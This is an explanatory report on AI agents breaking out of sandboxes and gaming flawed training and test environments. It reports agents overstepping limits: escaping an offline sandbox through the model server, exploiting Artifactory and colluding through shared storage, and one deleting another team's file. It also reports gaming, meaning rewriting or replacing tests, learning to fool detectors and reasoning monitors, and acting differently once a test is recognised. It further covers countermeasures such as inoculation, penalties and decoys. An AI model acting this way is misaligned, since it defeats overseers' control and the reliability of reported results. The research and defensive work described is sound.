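Prime Intellect, a company that develops models and training tools, found a simpler route out of a sandbox while preparing to test monitors that can stop an agent during a run. *Uncovering a universal offline sandbox escape*, which the company published in August, describes a sandbox containing a small code repository. The agent had to recover a code word from a file, but the developers had removed the file and the Git history that contained it and had turned off web access, so they expected every model to fail.

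In tests of three models at several levels of reasoning effort, one run of GPT-5.6 Sol Pro found the code word. The agent program ran inside the sandbox, so it needed a connection to the server that ran the model. Like many such servers, this one accepts a web address in place of an uploaded file and fetches the contents itself. The agent used this feature to find the original repository on GitHub and read the word. Prime Intellect reviewed the records and found no access to anything beyond the intended public resources. One success is too few to usefully estimate how often agents would find this route.

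This incident most closely matches the confused deputy weakness (CWE-441). The intermediate server forwarded the agent's request as an ordinary call to the model, and the model provider fetched a page that the sandbox could not reach. Server-side request forgery fits less well because the provider's server was offering a documented function and the page was public. The environment lacked an outbound access rule that covered requests made on the sandbox's behalf as well as requests from the sandbox itself.

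Prime Intellect then examined popular open-source programs for running models and found that some would also fetch addresses on an internal network, which would let an attacker discover private services. It calls this risk server-side request forgery and recommends protecting the model servers used in internal training runs as well as public ones.

### Would a threat model have listed these routes?

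A *threat model* sets out what a system must protect, who might attack it and how they could get in. A standard threat model should have included the route through Artifactory. *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story* (Horatau, 2026), a security engineer's analysis, calls the incident a classic isolation failure because every agent could reach a shared component with network access. A flaw that could let an attacker plant false content in Artifactory's store was already public as CVE-2024-6915, and AVID, a database of AI vulnerabilities, lists it as a risk to AI supply chains. In July, OpenAI's agents used a new flaw to plant a false container image there, although OpenAI found no sign that any system ran the image.

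OpenAI had considered unauthorised outbound traffic, but it seems to have assumed when designing its controls that agents would use Artifactory to install packages, not attack it. That was a strange assumption for a benchmark in which agents have to exploit software, and OpenAI should have dropped it after 8 May, when an agent in training tried and failed to reach the internet through the same service. Threat modelling would not have predicted the particular flaws, but it could have led OpenAI to consider what would happen if Artifactory had one.

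The agents' co-operation would have been easier to overlook. Security engineers know that attackers can collude and that shared storage can carry hidden messages, but environment builders usually treat runs as independent attempts. The model server is similarly easy to miss because builders may think of it as part of the agent, when it is also a service that the agent can call with its own requests.

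An environment's boundary has to include every such service, because an agent can reach whatever the service will contact for it. A builder can find the real boundary by listing the services that the sandbox can call, adding everything that those services can contact, and repeating this until the list stops growing. For the date-library task, the list might include:

- the package store, which can download the library's next release from a public registry
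- the model server, which can open the library's page on GitHub
- every other run that can write to the same package store, since one of them may already have found the fix

The sandbox is supposed to be offline, but the agent can still reach the published fix by three routes. The builder can test for the first two by asking each service to fetch a page from a web server the builder controls, then checking that server's log for the request. The builder can remove the route through the model server by running the agent program outside the sandbox and having it only send commands in, so that nothing inside needs to contact the model.

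### Fixes and disclosure

Prime Intellect changed its environment library, verifiers, so that a task's network rules also cover web searches and file requests that go through the model server. Meridian Labs made similar changes to two evaluation tools, Inspect and Inspect SWE. Before publication, Prime Intellect also warned several evaluation organisations, including METR and the UK's AI Security Institute. Two programs for running models, TensorRT LLM and NVIDIA Dynamo, now refuse to fetch remote content by default. SGLang, another such program, added an optional list of permitted sites, as vLLM had done earlier, so both protect only developers who set up the list.

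OpenAI removed Artifactory from its research sandboxes. It now runs high-risk code in virtual machines behind two separate layers of network controls. It also monitors the reasoning of models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever they have tools in training or evaluation. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company fixed the faults in its dataset processing, rebuilt the affected servers and replaced the stolen credentials.

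The flaws in Artifactory went through the usual disclosure process, in which the finder tells the vendor privately, the vendor prepares a fix, and a public notice then gives the flaw a CVE number and lists the affected versions. JFrog can assign these numbers itself. Willison (2026) counted eight in its release notes that were credited to OpenAI staff, whereas an entry in the OECD's *AI Models Discover Critical Software Vulnerabilities, Raising Cybersecurity Concerns* (2026) mentions nine flaws.

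JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) states that OpenAI had a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. That timing depends on which event JFrog counts as the first, because agents exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory from May to July. JFrog also has a commercial interest in appearing to fix flaws quickly.

CVE numbers work when the fault lies in a product such as Artifactory. They fit less well when every component works as documented and the fault lies in how a builder combined them. Neither incident revealed an equivalent channel for flaws in environments. Prime Intellect shared its finding through private warnings, software updates and a blog post. It observes that people who notice reward hacks tend to pass the knowledge on themselves, and calls for a broader exchange. AVID and the OECD's incident monitor record vulnerabilities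 and events, but a builder can't tell from their entries on Artifactory which environments are affected.

SWE-bench's users identified the Git history leak in 2025, yet the developers of several later models still found the same leak in their own training tasks. A shared record could list the affected versions of an environment, the weakness, the fix and a test. It would also need to identify unreliable scores and the models trained on the flawed version, since repairing an environment does not change a model that has already learned the exploit. In this case, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the research model and of others derived from it.

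Publishing such records in detail could help agents exploit environment flaws, just as the agents learned how to compute ExploitGym's flags from public material. That risk is a reason to tell builders privately first, as software researchers do, and to leave working exploits out of the public version.

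## Penalties, instructions and decoy exploits as alternatives to hardening

General Reasoning merged 305 fixes during a single training run, and after some of them its agents just moved on to another exploit. Fixes can also make a verifier so strict that it rejects honest solutions. If the flaws are practically endless, a developer might do better to assume that agents will find some of them, and to change what a model learns when it finds one.

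### Telling the model that cheating is acceptable

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic used the prompt to hint at some exploits, then trained models by reinforcement learning in coding environments where those exploits worked. According to *Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026), models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, co-operated with malicious people, sabotaged safety research and tried to subvert oversight. Researchers call this spread from one narrow habit *emergent misalignment*. A likely explanation is that the model already associates cheating with other bad conduct, so learning to cheat makes it more likely to do the rest.

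*Inoculation prompting* is meant to break that association. During training, the developer adds a line such as "Reward hacking is considered aligned behavior in this case" to the prompt, so an agent that rewrites its test results is doing something its developer has approved. MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models trained this way still cheated but did not misbehave more broadly. An advantage over patching is that the developer doesn't need to know what the flaws are.

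Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment with Llama-3.3-70B on 103 coding problems whose tests were wrong, so the model could pass only by cheating, for instance by ending the program before any test ran. They then tested the trained models in simulated conversations and two office scenarios, one where the model could use blackmail to stop the introduction of a monitoring system and one where it could frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. Misbehaviour rose only in runs where the model learned to cheat. Models trained with inoculation also cheated, but they misbehaved about as little as models that had never learned to cheat.

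Inoculation has not always helped. Golechha and colleagues (2026), whom Jose and Stastny cite, saw no measurable benefit on the models they tested. Jose and Stastny also tried to inoculate a model in advance by training it on about 56,000 invented documents that presented cheating as a useful way to find flaws. The model defended this view when questioned, but after it learned to cheat, it misbehaved more than models that had not been trained on the documents.

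In the same experiment, patching the exploits in the environment also kept misbehaviour low. Patching prevented the cheating as well as its spread to other misbehaviour, whereas inoculation prevented only the spread. An inoculated model can therefore still earn its reward by ending the program early, without learning to program.

### Penalties and screening

A developer who can detect exploits can instead leave the flaw open and stop exploits from earning reward. *Steering RL Training* compares inoculation with two ways of doing this, using Qwen3-4B, a small open model. The model had to solve medium and hard programming problems, and the prompt mentioned that a function called `run_tests()` would evaluate the answer. The model could define its own `run_tests()`, which replaced the real one. A developer could block this exploit by defining the tests after the model's code has run, so the experiment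 mainly serves as a stand-in for flaws that nobody has noticed.

Before training, the model used or attempted the exploit in 0.09% of answers. When trained without any countermeasure, it discovered the exploit in every run, within about 80 to 100 steps. The trained model cheated on 79% of new problems. On another 14%, it gave a correct answer but still replaced the test function.

The first countermeasure, a *penalty*, subtracts the value of a correct answer from the reward of any attempt the detector flags. Xiaomi did much the same with MiMo, using a grading model that set the reward for exploits to zero. The second, *screening*, drops flagged attempts from the batch so they do not affect the update. Each combination had three runs.

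| Detector | Accuracy in training | Cheating after penalties | Cheating after screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete set of correct tests | 100% | About 0% | 0.9% |
| Probe that reads the model's internal activity | About 80% with penalties | 0% | One run learned the exploit |
| Language-model judge | About 50% | Below 20% in every run | Two runs learned the exploit |

With the perfect detector, both methods produced models that programmed better than those trained in an environment without the flaw, though the experimenters could not explain why. Screening worked less well because it removed successful exploits but kept correct answers that also replaced the test function. As a result, models continued to replace the function more and more often.

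More accurate detectors did not always prevent the exploit more reliably. When the experimenters made 10% of the perfect detector's verdicts wrong, the model learned the exploit in one of the three penalty runs, while the less accurate probe prevented it in all three. The judge caught roughly 85 to 95% of exploits but also flagged many legitimate answers, and the models trained with it became noticeably worse at coding. With only three runs per combination, some of these differences could be due to chance.

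A short calculation shows how a penalty can fail even when the detector catches most exploits. In the earlier group of 100 attempts at the date-library task, ten honest successes and five exploits each earned 1, and the rest earned 0. Suppose that the detector catches four of the five exploits and cancels their reward. The exploits then earn 0.2 on average, but the whole group averages only 0.11, so training still favours them. If the detector catches a share *r* of the exploits and the penalty is *p*, training favours exploits on average whenever

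1 − *rp* > (10 + 5(1 − *rp*)) / 100

To prevent this, the detector must catch about 89% of exploits with a penalty of 1, but only 45% with a penalty of 2. However, if the detector wrongly flags an honest solution, the larger penalty lowers its reward to −1, which is worse than failing the task.

Screening can also fail when it removes too many attempts. In one run, the probe flagged more than half of all attempts. The few exploits it missed then made up a large part of what remained, and the model learned from them quickly.

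Inoculation gave the least reliable protection. Some inoculated models rarely cheated once the experimenters removed the prompt, but others cheated almost all the time. The most protective prompt described the exploit explicitly, but it also harmed coding performance the most. *Steering RL Training* measured only the cheating itself, while MacDiarmid and colleagues measured whether cheating spread to other misbehaviour, so the findings do not contradict each other.

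### Learning to exploit the detector

A detector that affects the reward becomes part of the trusted base, and the model can learn to exploit its flaws too. In the runs where Qwen3-4B learned to cheat despite a detector, the detector's accuracy fell by about 16 percentage points over training. In one run, the model's answers grew unusually long, and the judge was worse at recognising exploits in long answers. In another, the model began adding unnecessary comments and misleading explanations to its code, which seemed to help exploits get past the probe. The experimenters describe the second pattern as speculative, and there were too few runs to show that evasion caused the drop in accuracy.

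Baker and colleagues (2025), whom Khursheed and colleagues cite, found a similar problem with detectors that monitor a model's reasoning. These detectors caught far more cheating than ones that monitored only the model's actions, but models trained against them learned to hide their intentions.

The perfect detector in the Qwen3-4B experiment was the complete test suite. A developer with such a detector could use it as the verifier, which would remove the flaw from the environment. Penalties are therefore a real alternative only when the detector is too slow, expensive or unreliable to decide the whole reward, or when the fault is not in the scoring code. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions*, a conference paper on the same work, describes an example of the second case, in which a model was trained on medical conversations and part of the reward was for flattering the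 user. Isolation or access control would not have helped, because the environment worked as designed.

### Training a model not to cheat

A developer might instead try to give the model a character that resists cheating before training it in any flawed environment. Khursheed and colleagues tested this with copies of gpt-oss-20b that they had trained to follow a short constitution, using invented documents, example answers and reinforcement learning with a judge that checked for compliance. The copies still learned to cheat at coding.

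To remind the model of the rules during the coding training, the experimenters also devoted about a quarter of each step to questions about the constitution, with a reward for following it. This did not reduce cheating on code, perhaps because the questions were single exchanges and the coding tasks were long. Including reasons for the rules in the constitution also made little difference.

Character training may have made some cheating harder to detect. Three language-model monitors, each set to flag 2% of honest work, caught a smaller share of the character-trained models' exploits on repair tasks. These models seemed to cheat on tasks where exploits were harder to recognise. The experiment was a severe test, since every coding environment had an exploit and the model was small. A larger model that encountered exploits only occasionally might retain more of its trained character.

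### Decoys and the effect of instructions

The easiest measure is to ask the agent not to cheat. Testing whether this works requires counting how often the agent cheats, which is hard to do reliably because human reviewers and language-model judges both miss cases.

Security teams can detect intruders by planting a false credential, such as a password that opens nothing, where an intruder would look. No legitimate user needs it, so any attempt to use it raises an alarm. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) applied this idea to text-based games by planting exploits whose use a program can detect. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) extended it to the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1. They copied each task's reference solution and tests into a folder called `admin` and installed a program that recorded every access to those files.

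Five models attempted every task with each of five prompts. One prompt had no warning. The others warned of a possible vulnerability, warned of an information leak, banned the use of solution and test files, or banned reading `admin`. The table shows the share of runs in which the agent accessed the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Vulnerability | Leak | Solutions and tests banned | `admin` banned |
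|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

For four of the models, specific instructions worked much better than vague ones. But a developer who knows enough to ban reading `admin` could delete the folder instead. The general warning about a vulnerability is closer to what a developer could write about an unknown flaw, and it left access rates between 12% and 60%. Even an exact ban can have loopholes, since GLM-5.2 reasoned that an order not to read the files did not forbid running them.

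The rates without a warning probably overstate dishonesty, because a note in the folder explained what the files were for but did not tell agents to leave them alone. In one run, Claude Opus 5 read the tests, disclosed this in its final report and offered to redo the work without them. In another respect the rates are too low, because the recording program detects only the planted exploits.

*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested instructions on 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks. Without an instruction, 37% of passes involved cheating. A strict prompt that listed forbidden behaviour and threatened automatic failure cut the overall cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more when told not to, and the remaining cheating shifted from searching the web to probing the test infrastructure. MIRI reproduces an older result in which a model cheated more (95% against 80%)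 when asked to use only the methods the task's designer probably intended.

These experiments tested finished models. During training, an instruction not to cheat could backfire more seriously. If the exploit still earns reward, training reinforces attempts in which the model ignored the instruction. Inoculation avoids this by permitting the exploit, so a developer can't get the full benefit of both inoculation and an instruction not to cheat.

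Decoys could be more useful in training as an alarm. A developer could include a few tasks with planted exploits, give no reward for using them, and track how often the model tries to. A rise in attempts would suggest that the model was learning to cheat in some other environment, even if nobody knew which one.

### Models that were slow to learn exploits

The urgency of hardening depends partly on how readily models learn to exploit flaws. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, each with its own flawed verifier. Its researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters on these problems and had great difficulty getting them to cheat at all. Reward grew about five times faster than the gap between the flawed verifiers' scores and a secure verifier's. Part of that gap came from genuine attempts with bugs that the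 flawed tests missed.

In *Steering RL Training*, by contrast, a smaller model of the same family, Qwen3-4B, learned to cheat in every run. Differences between the environments may explain the conflicting results. Qwen3-4B could use one exploit on every problem, and the prompt named the function it had to replace. EleutherAI's exploits varied from problem to problem, so success with one did little to reinforce another. Li, Pandey and Chen saw the same contrast in their multiplication experiment. If this explanation is right, unrelated flaws may do little harm for some time, and developers should repair shared scoring code first.

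The EleutherAI researchers then fine-tuned models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When asked to look for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the new ones. Without that request, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. The models were about equally able to cheat but differed in how inclined they were to do it, and inclination can change much faster than ability during training.

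### Cheating rates of the newest models

In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute found cheating in all five frontier models it tested on cybersecurity tasks (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). More recent figures look much better for some developers. They come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company Gray Swan launched on 1 December to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The test covers 25 scenarios in 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). The table combines Gray Swan's figures with others from a Ukrainian news report, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (InternetUA, 2026).

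| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

OpenAI and Anthropic have made progress, but a new model does not necessarily have a low rate. Gemini 4 Hydrogen's results are only days older than those for GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan also counts failures other than verifier exploits. In one of its scenarios, an agent asked to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was using.

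A model's cheating rate on one test is a poor predictor of its rate on another. Roth and colleagues ran four of their models on two other cheating benchmarks. The models cheated on 78 to 100% of tasks in one, where the tests contradicted the instructions, and on at most 2% in the other.

A model may also exploit decoys less often because it has recognised them. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a planted shortcut, which it took in 34% of runs. Adding a line that said the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour cut this to 7%. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. On a Terminal-Bench 4.0 task with a genuine flaw, Fable 5.2 moved some of its work outside the part of the program that the verifier measured. peralice calls the findings, which come from a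 few days' work, very tentative. If they hold up, developers will need decoys that look like ordinary mistakes.

### When a stronger model meets an old flaw

Even an accurately measured low rate of cheating would be weak protection in training, because reinforcement learning needs very few successes to reinforce an exploit. Qwen3-4B used the exploit in 0.09% of attempts at the start of training, or about once every four steps with batches of 256 attempts, and in 79% by the end. At GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8%, a batch the size of MiMo's would contain about 200 attempts to cheat. The rates come from different tasks, so this comparison shows only the scale.

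A flaw may go unused simply because no model has found it, so BenchShield reports available exploits separately from their use. Zhong and colleagues uncovered the KernelBench exploit only when the hacker could read the verifier's code, but the flaw existed before then. A stronger model, or one with thousands of rewarded attempts to learn from, might have found it without the code.

Where agents share their work, one agent's discovery of an exploit may be enough for others to start cheating. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six frontier models. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Rejecting the cheat did not reliably prevent this, as 34% of agents still cheated after an AI reviewer rejected it. In General Reasoning's shared workspaces,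 one agent's cheat could be visible to eight others.

Developers also have to repeat inoculation, penalties and character training for each new model, and the effects varied between models and even between runs. They can reuse a repaired environment with new models, though they still have to check the repair against stronger attackers.
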